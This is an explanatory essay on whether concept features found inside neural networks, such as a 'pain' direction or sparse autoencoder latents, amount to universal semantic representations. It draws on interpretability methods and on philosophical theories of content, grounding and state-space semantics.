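# Can concept features in neural networks serve as universal semantic representations?

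## What a concept feature is and what universality would require

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers, or combinations of them, rise and fall with things that people have words for. One may be high whenever a text concerns pain and low otherwise, while another tracks promises or the number seven. Researchers call such an internal quantity a feature, and a feature that tracks a concept people can name is a concept feature. These features form during training without anyone designing them. Networks trained separately by different groups often have features for what look like the same concepts. This raises the question of whether the features form a common set of meanings shared across networks, languages, and perhaps different kinds of minds.

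Linguists proposed such a common stock long before there were neural networks to search. The classic statement is Katz and Fodor's *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), which uses the English word "bachelor" as an example. The word can mean a man who has never married, a young knight serving under another knight, the holder of the lowest academic degree, or a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. Katz and Fodor drew the four senses as a tree. Its branches carry semantic markers such as (Human), (Animal) and (Male), and each branch ends in a "distinguisher", which holds whatever is peculiar to that sense. The same markers apply across many words. The contrast of (Male) and (Female) that separates "bachelor" from "spinster" also separates "uncle" from "aunt" and "bull" from "cow". Since "pain" cannot carry the marker (Physical Object), the theory can also explain why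 "The pain weighs three pounds" sounds wrong. Markers are theoretical constructs, which Katz and Fodor compared to the atom and the gene, and the theory of each language draws its markers from a single list for all languages. Philosophers have disputed whether such labels explain meaning at all, but the proposal gives a definite idea of a universal semantic representation, as a component of meaning that recurs across the vocabulary and across languages.

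### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the evidence about concept features comes from transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the transformer computes at one layer for one piece of input. The list usually has thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with that many dimensions.

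For every token the transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has collected at the token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as

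$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention step. Layers only ever add, so the vector after layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have contributed. This is why an activation can carry more than a dictionary entry would. "Pain" in "a pain in the knee" and "pain" in "my boss is a pain" begin from the same vector, and the attention steps then add whatever the neighbouring words supply.

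### Neurons

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single number in the list. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, find the ones that make the neuron most active, and look for what they have in common. With image networks, they can also generate a picture that makes the neuron as active as possible, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes.

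Whether a single number is worth studying as a possible concept feature depends on where it is in the network. Inside an MLP, each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. This makes each axis different from other directions in the space. The residual stream has no such step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could therefore mix all its axes together and undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically with completely different numbers inside. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to correspond to a concept.

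Even in MLPs, the method often works poorly. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024) give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare in large language models, though some researchers have recently found MLP neurons easier to interpret than this suggests.

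### Directions and probes

A concept may instead correspond to a direction that involves many neurons. In a famous but contested example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction in the space represented gender.

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Collect activations $h_s$ for a set $P$ of sentences that involve the concept and a set $C$ of control sentences that do not, average each set, and subtract:

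$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} h_s - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} h_s$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the concept sentences averaged (3, 1) while the controls averaged (1, 1). Then $v$ is (2, 0). We score a new sentence by multiplying its activation by $v$ entry by entry and adding the results, an operation called the dot product. A sentence at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 5. The average concept sentence scores 6 and the average control 2, so the new sentence scores closer to the concept average. Its second number, 4, differs from both averages but doesn't affect the score, because the two averages have the same second number.

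The weakness of this method is that the direction $v$ contains everything that separates the chosen sentences from the chosen controls. If the concept sentences are gloomier or longer on average, gloom or length can end up in $v$ too. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 language models. They therefore contrasted five kinds of pain with five kinds of control: fear, other negative emotion, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensation and neutral statements. They then removed from $v$ the directions along which the control sentences varied most.

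Researchers usually measure how well a direction separates two sets of sentences by AUC, the chance that a random concept sentence scores higher than a random control. If two concept sentences score 6 and 3 and two controls score 4 and 2, the concept sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Tagliabue and colleagues got AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model, on sentences they had not used to build the direction, taken from the more natural-sounding of their two sets. An AUC depends on the choice of controls, since sentences about pain are much easier to tell apart from sentences about train timetables than from sentences about grief.

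Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The direction (2, 0) has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1) and of 0 with (0, 5). When *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) rebuilt the pain direction of one Llama model from the published recipe, the cosine between the rebuilt direction and the original was 1.0000. Such a comparison only makes sense within one network because, as Elhage and colleagues explained, the axes of a second network's residual stream have no fixed relation to those of the first.

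A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off activations. Training a linear probe also produces a direction, which is adjusted step by step until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. Nonlinear probes can pick up concepts that linear probes cannot, but their results are harder to trust. Davies and Khakzar warn that a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, regardless of what the network under study has learned.

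### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both methods require someone to choose the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn directions without a list of concepts. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more features than their activations have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also produces a weak signal on its neighbours. This interference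 is tolerable if the features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the weak signals. Adding dimensions quickly reduces the crowding, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

If large language models also store features in superposition, that would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would help represent many features. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove superposition.

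An SAE tries to undo the packing. It is a second network, with a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ far more numerous than the dimensions of the activations, and its task is to rebuild each activation $x$ as a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength of dictionary entry, or latent, number $i$. If every $d_i$ has length 1, training makes the following quantity as small as it can:

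$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which is needed because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can generally reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them mixtures of thousands of entries in which no single entry corresponds to anything in particular. The penalty favours reconstructions with few active entries, on the assumption that a given token involves only a few of the concepts the network has learned. Counting active entries would match this aim more directly, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Training therefore penalizes the sum of activation strengths instead, which can make a latent weak even when its concept is clearly present.

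In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. People, rather than the SAE, chose this label after reading the texts that activated the latent most strongly, and another model then rated how well the description fitted. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

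Searching without a list is less accurate. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each layer examined. Difference of means was among the best at detecting whether a text contained the concept, and SAEs did much worse. SAEs also did poorly at steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat the simple methods at steering.

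### Four claims about one feature

The phrase "a pain feature" can mean that the feature tracks pain, that the network uses it, that other networks have the same one, or that it means pain. Each claim needs different evidence, but researchers often use the word "feature" in ways that blur them. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if changing it affects behaviour, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the word to any subspace of a network's representations, meaningful or not.

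A feature **tracks** a concept when its activity correlates with the concept's presence. To test this, researchers record its activity on many inputs, including controls that resemble examples of the concept. Wu and colleagues included texts that use an ambiguous word in the wrong sense, to catch features that respond to the word rather than the concept. A good score establishes only a modest claim. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the pain analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. A direction made from averaged word vectors still separated pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88, though it did much worse against intense positive experiences. Much of the separation between pain sentences and everyday statements was therefore available from word choice alone.

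Showing that a model **uses** a feature requires intervention. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal is readable from that layer, but an earlier layer may encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusals. To show that the layer affects refusal, one must change its activations and observe that the refusals change, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. The intervention also needs a control, because any large enough change to the activations disturbs a network. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* used random directions as a control, scaling them until they disrupted the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%.

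To test for **sharing**, a researcher has to compare directions in two networks whose axes are scrambled relative to each other, so matching directions can't be identified by their numbers. Two directions could instead count as a match if they are active on the same inputs, for instance, or if one maps onto the other under a translation between the two spaces that also holds for other features. Applying the same method to many networks does not establish such a match. Tagliabue and colleagues obtained a pain direction in all 25 of their models, but a difference of means always returns some direction, and a high AUC in each model shows only that each direction separates the sentences, possibly by different cues. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge, and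 find the strong version less well supported.

**Meaning** makes error possible. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. Smoke without fire is not an error. If a pain feature activates on a sentence about a numb limb, the correlation behind the tracking claim weakens slightly. The activation is an error only if the feature has content, so that its activity means "pain here".

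What would give a feature its content is a philosophical question, but some accounts name conditions that experiments can check. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) holds that an internal state represents something if four conditions are all met: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets because a traveller uses its information about the streets and not its information about the ink. On this account, recording and intervention can provide much of the evidence that a state is a representation. They leave open what exactly the state represents, and Yetman takes no side on whether language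 models represent the world or only properties of text. This matters a good deal for pain, because a feature for the kinds of sentence in which people talk about pain could pass many of the same tests as a feature for pain.

None of the later claims follows from the earlier ones. Two networks might share a feature that neither uses, or one that both use but that responds to gloomy vocabulary in both.

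### Senses of "universal"

The claim that networks share features has several versions, depending on what varies while the feature stays the same. The weakest is universality across training runs, where the networks have the same design and training data but different random initializations. Universality across architectures requires the same feature to appear in networks of different designs, often trained on different data.

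A feature can be universal across languages and kinds of input within a single network. The standard example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Anthropic describes it as active on the bridge's name in English and on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. These findings do not show that any other network has such a feature. Conversely, a hundred networks might each form a feature that responds to the English word "pain" but to nothing in French. That feature would be universal across training runs but useless as a semantic marker.

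Universality across minds would require humans, and possibly animals, to share the feature. To test for this, a researcher has to compare activations with brain recordings or behaviour, across systems that differ in their bodies and histories as well as their wiring. Katz and Fodor's list of markers already goes some way towards this kind of universality. In their sense, a marker belongs to both English and Japanese only if it figures in the theory of English, which must fit what English speakers understand, and in the theory of Japanese, which must fit what a different group of people understands. It is not enough for one bilingual system to treat the two languages alike.

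## Philosophical arguments about what gives an internal marker its meaning

A marker might explain nothing about meaning even if it belonged to the theory of every human language. Lewis (1970) raised this objection in *General Semantics* against the linguists who had adopted Katz and Fodor's proposal. Markers are symbols of an artificial language, which Lewis called Markerese, and attaching them to an English sentence only translates it into that language. Translating it into Latin would do about as well. Someone who knows neither English nor Latin could use a word list to replace "pain" with "dolor" every time, and still not know how the world must be for "Anna is in pain" to be true. Lewis wrote, "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Markers like (Male) and (Human) seem informative because the reader already understands them.

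Lewis's method was to ask what a meaning does and then find something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true in any given situation, so he modelled it as a function whose output is true or false. The input is a package of facts he called an index, which includes a possible world, a time, a place and a speaker. If the speaker is Anna and the time is noon, "I am in pain" is true at that index if Anna is in pain at noon in that world. For a noun such as "pig", the function gives the set of things that are pigs at each index. Lewis admitted that these functions are not full meanings, since all tautologies would share the same one, but they do relate words to things that are not words.

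A dictionary of features, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, looks open to the same charge. The labels are English phrases, which tell us something only because we know English. Without them, we have a numbered list of directions. A list of active features also doesn't give the truth conditions of a sentence. "The dog bit the nurse" and "The nurse bit the dog" might both activate features for dogs, nurses and biting, but one can be true while the other is false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that a feature could represent an object, a property or an entire fact, and that it is an open question how models might build representations of facts out of smaller parts.

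The obvious reply is that features, unlike written markers, have causes and effects. Text activates a feature, which can then change what the network writes next, even if nobody has labelled it. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that has causes and effects, from its *content*, the thing represented. A network already contains vehicles, whereas Markerese puts none inside the speaker unless one adds a psychological theory.

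I think this answers half of Lewis's complaint. A feature is more than a word in another language because it has causes and effects, but so does everything else, and most things are not true or false. Lewis distinguished describing a semantic system from describing the facts that make it the one a population uses. For features, the corresponding tasks are to assign a content, such as pain, and to say what makes that assignment correct. A theory of content attempts the second task.

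### What a pain feature could mean

An invented feature in a language model is active on four of the five sentences below. The middle columns show whether its activity would be correct under each of four possible meanings: someone in the text is in bodily pain, the text mentions pain, someone in the text has an injury, or someone in the text is in pain or sad.

| Sentence | Pain | Talk of pain | Injury | Pain or sadness | Feature |
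|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burn hurt all night. | yes | yes | yes | yes | active |
| A painful migraine kept him in bed. | yes | yes | no | yes | active |
| The patient reports no pain today. | no | yes | no | no | active |
| He wept for weeks after the funeral. | no | no | no | yes | active |
| The soldier lost a finger without noticing. | no | no | yes | no | inactive |

If the feature means pain, it is wrong about the patient and the funeral. If it means talk of pain, it is wrong only about the funeral. If it means pain or sadness, it is wrong only about the patient. If it means injury, it is wrong about four of the five sentences. But "talk of pain, or sadness" fits all five. For any record of activity, some content with enough "or"s will fit, and a feature with that content would never make a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

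The candidate "pain or sadness" differs from plain "pain" by adding another condition that activates the feature. "Talk of pain" differs by referring to a later stage in the causal chain, in which someone's pain leads to their words and the words become the network's tokens. A theory of content could rule out the first candidate without ruling out the second.

### Causes and information

The simplest theories make content a matter of what a state carries information about, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Fred Dretske gave a strict definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981): a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. Suppose a feature is active on 100 sentences, of which 90 describe pain and 10 describe sadness. Then

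$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{active}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{pain or sadness} \mid \text{active}) = 1$$

On the strict definition, the feature carries information about the disjunction but not about pain. If a probability of 0.9 is enough, the feature also carries information about pain, but it still carries information about the disjunction, because "A or B" is always at least as probable as "A".

Proposed definitions of meaning in neural networks have the same problem. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the concept. If the unit is also active on broom bristles, it means "whiskers" slightly less, but the definition gives no basis for calling that activity a mistake. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, says that a group of neurons denotes a property if a second network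 can predict the property from their activity with a score above some threshold. Allen accepts that one group may denote several properties.

Allen's own experiment shows why the threshold matters. He trained a network on 633,586 chess positions to choose which piece to move, then trained linear classifiers on its activations. The classifiers were 77% accurate at identifying whether White was ahead in material, but White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so always answering "yes" would have been almost as accurate.

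Dretske tried to explain how a signal can be wrong by appealing to a learning period. On his account, whatever a signal carries information about while the system is learning becomes its content, and later activations with other causes are mistakes. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls Dretske's project the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, and locates its difficulty at this step. The usual objection is that a sad sentence would also have activated a pain feature during learning if one had appeared, so the feature carried information about pain or sadness all along. The objection is stronger for language models. Their training has a definite end, unlike an animal's learning, but the training text already contains many sentences about grief, numbness and annoying people, so these other causes are present during learning.

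Jerry Fodor suggested that errors depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on errors. On this view, sadness activates a pain feature only because pain does, so breaking the link from pain to the feature would also break the link from sadness, but not the reverse. This could rule out "pain or sadness" as the feature's meaning. It does badly at ruling out "talk of pain", though, because pain reaches a text-trained network only through text. If text about pain stopped activating the feature, pain would stop activating it too, whereas descriptions of fictional pain would still activate it even if nobody had ever been hurt. Fodor's test therefore seems to favour "talk of pain" over "pain" as the feature's meaning.

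### Function and history

Teleological theories, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, explain what a state means by what it is for. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's approach, the signal in the frog's brain means something like "food here", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. The signal is therefore wrong when the thing is a pellet, however reliably pellets trigger it. Theorists who agree that function matters can still disagree about the frog. Karen Neander looked instead at what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to, and put the content closer to "small, dark, moving thing".

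In a network, training plays the part of natural selection. A pain feature survives training because later layers use it to predict the next token better. For that use to succeed, the next words mostly had to be the sort that follow talk of pain, whether or not anybody was hurting. This favours "talk of pain" over "pain" as the feature's meaning. But if sad passages continue in similar ways, with sympathy and offers of help, then activity on the funeral sentence also improved prediction, and the theory again allows "or sadness" as part of the meaning. The theory gives a definite answer only where training rewarded one candidate meaning and not the others.

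Theories that base a feature's meaning on its history also have an awkward consequence, which Donald Davidson's story of Swampman illustrates. Swampman is an exact copy of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained model, every feature would have the same causes and effects as in the trained model, but on a strictly historical theory none would have content. Many people find this hard to believe. If such a theory is right, no experiment on the finished network could settle what a feature means without evidence about its training.

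### Inference and structure

A different approach locates meaning in the relations between representations. According to inferential role theories, a word gets its meaning from the inferences people make to and from statements containing it. The word "and" is a simple case, because anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", fully understands it. A pain feature might get its role from being active after mentions of burns and from leading the model to predict a wish for relief or the question "Where does it hurt?"

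This does help with sadness. If activity on the funeral sentence led the model to recommend a painkiller, the model would be treating grief as bodily pain, which looks like a mistake. But this doesn't settle how the representations connect to the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that indefinitely many systems of representations are internally coherent, so something besides coherence must pick out the one that fits our world. A long fantasy novel, for example, can be as coherent as a history book. The problem arises for "pain" because it refers to something, unlike "and".

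Structural theories explain meaning by resemblance, as when a map represents a place because its distances match distances on the ground. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words paired with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The model then did well at producing codes for colour words that were not in the examples. It had apparently learned, from text, relations between colour words that resemble the relations between colours.

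However, very different things can share a structure. Mild, moderate and severe pain might lie in order along a direction, but so might degrees of sadness, noise or debt. More generally, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, given any structure with *n* elements, one can define relations on any other *n* things that copy it exactly. Requiring a richer structure with independently specified relations would rule out noise and debt. It would do less to separate pain from talk of pain, because the better people describe pain, the more closely the structure of their descriptions matches that of pain itself. Structural theorists therefore usually add causal or historical conditions, which bring back the problems described above.

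### Error and Harding's criteria

The possibility of error in an internal state also matters for explaining a model's failures. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can represent a word as a verb when it is a noun.

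Harding splits the network at a chosen layer. The earlier part turns a sentence $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later part turns $h(s)$ into an output. The activations represent a property $Z$, such as part of speech, under three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it must be possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

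Roughly, an activation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Harding offers the criteria as parts that different theories of content can use, and turns them into tests using probes and changes to activations. Some interpretability researchers have adopted them. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use them in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* to specify when activations count as representations.

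Applying the definition of incorrectness to the pain feature means looking at its downstream effects. If its activity after "The patient reports no pain today" makes the model write as though the patient were hurting, the feature looks like a mistaken "someone is in pain". If later layers combine the activity with the negation and the model continues sensibly, the activity did no harm, and the feature more likely contributes the concept of pain, or the topic, to a larger representation. Similarly, if the activity led the model to recommend a painkiller after the funeral sentence, that would suggest the feature means pain and was misapplied, while generic sympathy would fit the meaning "pain or sadness".

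These tests can only compare candidates that someone has thought of, since the researcher has to choose $Z$. They also require interventions that affect one candidate without affecting the others. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that a popular method, Iterative Null Space Projection, doesn't meet this requirement. The method repeatedly trains a linear classifier for a property and removes the direction it finds, which can remove a confounding property along with the intended one.

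*Use and usability* (2026) shows that whether a neural response counts as a misrepresentation depends on the assumptions researchers bring. For example, a brain area may respond both to faces and to objects that look like faces. Measured by information alone, it carries information about face-like things. Calling its response to an object a misrepresentation requires a further assumption, such as that faces are what matters to the animal. Researchers could instead assume that the rest of the brain can use only what a linear decoder could read, in which case the best linear decoder's mistakes may count as misrepresentations. They make the same assumption whenever they treat a linear probe's errors as a network's errors.

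Harding's scheme ties representation to a task, so a feature might represent pain when the model answers medical questions but only represent talk of pain when it continues a novel. Yetman thinks this loses too much generality. He also rejects Harding's separate criterion for error, because he thinks neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But without some standard of error, it is hard to see why the feature would represent "pain" rather than "pain or anything else that activates it".

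### Networks trained only on text

The "talk of pain" reading is persuasive because many language models have only ever received text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the underlying worry in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every definition would lead to more symbols, and none would lead to the things they stand for. The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks, is whether a network's vectors can be about the world independently of the people who interpret them.

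In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that learning the patterns in a language is not enough to learn what it means. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing to it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that prediction because language models often answer such questions plausibly. They ask instead whether the signals would lack meaning even if the islanders never noticed the switch.

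They first distinguish five things that people call grounding. Representations may connect to things in the world (referential), to sensory and motor representations (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to shared understanding in conversation (communicative), or to a store of knowledge (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's worry, because each of the others connects representations to further representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution, which was to ground symbols in sensory representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

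Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich sensory representations, but it would still learn from records, as a language model does. They conclude that adding pictures or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that reference requires the two conditions that teleological theories supply. Internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

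The causal condition is the easier one to meet. People wrote the training text partly in response to the world, so a model's states are causally connected to the world through those people. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. The same might hold for pain. A person born unable to feel pain can refer to other people's pain, even if something is missing from their grasp of what it is like.

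For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kinds they prefer. If people prefer true answers, the model's success depends on the facts, and internal states that help produce true answers can acquire the function of tracking those facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a network trained to predict legal moves in a board game comes to track the position of the pieces.

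The weak point is that training rewards what raters judge to be true. A persuasive falsehood earns the same reward as a truth, so one could argue that the selected function is to track what raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a related worry by noting that a representation can have a function and often fail at it, as when prey animals treat harmless movements as predators. But their point is about how often a representation succeeds, so it doesn't address the objection about what counts as success. The case for a function that involves the world is stronger where raters check answers against the world or a program checks them automatically.

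Another objection would remain even with perfect raters. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words get their meanings from speakers' intentions, since the same expression can say different things on different occasions, and that language models lack the required attitudes. If this is right, it undermines the meaning of what a model writes, but it doesn't directly settle whether a feature inside the model has content, because an edge detector in the visual cortex seems to represent edges without having intentions.

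If features do have content, their labels may not describe it correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's training history and conditions of success are so unlike ours that its contents may be partly or wholly "alien", even though humans wrote the text it was trained on. The pain feature might then stand for some condition that helps with prediction but that no language has a word for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The two views are compatible if people can learn to understand concepts they did not have before, but a feature that stands for such a concept would be a poor candidate for a semantic marker of any existing human language.

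## Philosophical arguments about when two networks share a meaning

Suppose two language models each have a feature that activates on descriptions of burns and migraines. One model computes 2,000 numbers per layer and the other 8,000, so their activations can't be matched number by number. Even a complete theory of what gives one feature its content would not settle when two features have the same meaning. Philosophers began arguing about this in the early 1990s, when a typical network had a few dozen neurons.

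### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are places in its activation space, a view known as state-space semantics. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) describes them as points, regions or trajectories. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate his 1989 version, in which each concept occupies its own region, with a prototype, or most typical example, at the centre.

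Churchland's main example was a network that Garrison Cottrell had trained to recognise faces. It took 64-by-64-pixel photographs and had 80 neurons in its middle layer, so each photograph became a point in an 80-dimensional space. After training, the points for photographs of one woman, Mary, lay close together and near those for similar faces, and women's faces occupied a different part of the space from men's. When a grey bar covered a fifth of Mary's photograph, the network still identified her, and the middle layer represented her whole face, including the hidden eyes.

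Churchland holds that a point gets its meaning from its relations to other points. In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, Churchland compares such a point to one on a highway map. The grid reference "G-17" reveals little, because the printer could have rotated all the roads by 45 degrees relative to the grid. The point's distances from everything else on the map are what matter. The theory is therefore a form of holism, the doctrine that each concept's meaning depends on the others.

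### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the proposal in their 1992 book *Holism*. They thought two people could have the same space only if its dimensions meant the same thing for both. For example, a space might locate faces by nose width, eye separation and mouth fullness. If we replaced nose width with the body weight of the face's owner, nearness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. So we need to know which dimensions mean the same before we can compare positions in two spaces, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote their verdict that "this is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

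Holism raises another difficulty. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine two people who agree about Nebraska except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space then has a dimension that the second's lacks. Fodor and Lepore argue that the semantic-space theory doesn't determine whether the two people's concepts of Nebraska are similar, because it defines similarity only for concepts located on the same dimensions. If every belief affects every concept, no two people with different beliefs share any concept, which would seem to make communication and psychology impossible.

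They also asked how the dimensions get their own meanings. If "dog" gets its meaning from its position on dimensions such as colour and size, something else must explain what the colour dimension means. Churchland could appeal to a causal link between red things and activity along that dimension. But then a causal link between dogs and the concept "dog" might explain the meaning of "dog" just as well, and the explanation would not need the concept's position in the space.

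Part of Churchland's answer was that trained networks don't have dimensions like nose width. Each of the 80 neurons in the face network responded most strongly to a blurred, vaguely facelike pattern that covered the whole image. If the dimensions have no ordinary meanings, two networks have to be compared without matching their dimensions by meaning.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

Aarre Laakso and Cottrell developed such a comparison, first in the 1998 conference paper and then in a journal article, *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They gave the same inputs to two networks, measured the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. The networks could have different numbers of neurons because the method never compared individual neurons across networks.

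Here is a small invented case. Network A has two neurons and network B has three.

| | Pain | Itch | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Activation in B | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 2.2, 2.6) | (4, 7, 9) |

In network A, the distance from pain to itch is 1, from itch to seven is 4, and from pain to seven is 5. In network B, the same distances are 2, 8 and 10. No neuron in B has the same three values as a neuron in A, but every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

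Correlation ignores more than scale, however. If the distances in B were 3, 6 and 7, each would be 2 more than in A, and the correlation would still be 1. But the points in A lie on a straight line, since 1 + 4 = 5, whereas points at distances 3, 6 and 7 form a triangle. Churchland used a different formula, in which $d$ and $d'$ are corresponding distances in the two networks:

$$\mathrm{SIM} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|d - d'|}{d + d'}$$

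This gives 0.67 for the exact enlargement and 0.71 for the triangle, so the triangle counts as more similar to A than the enlargement does. Rescaling the distances first would fix that. Still, anyone who says two networks have "the same structure" has to decide which differences to ignore. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that researchers now have a great many competing measures to choose from.

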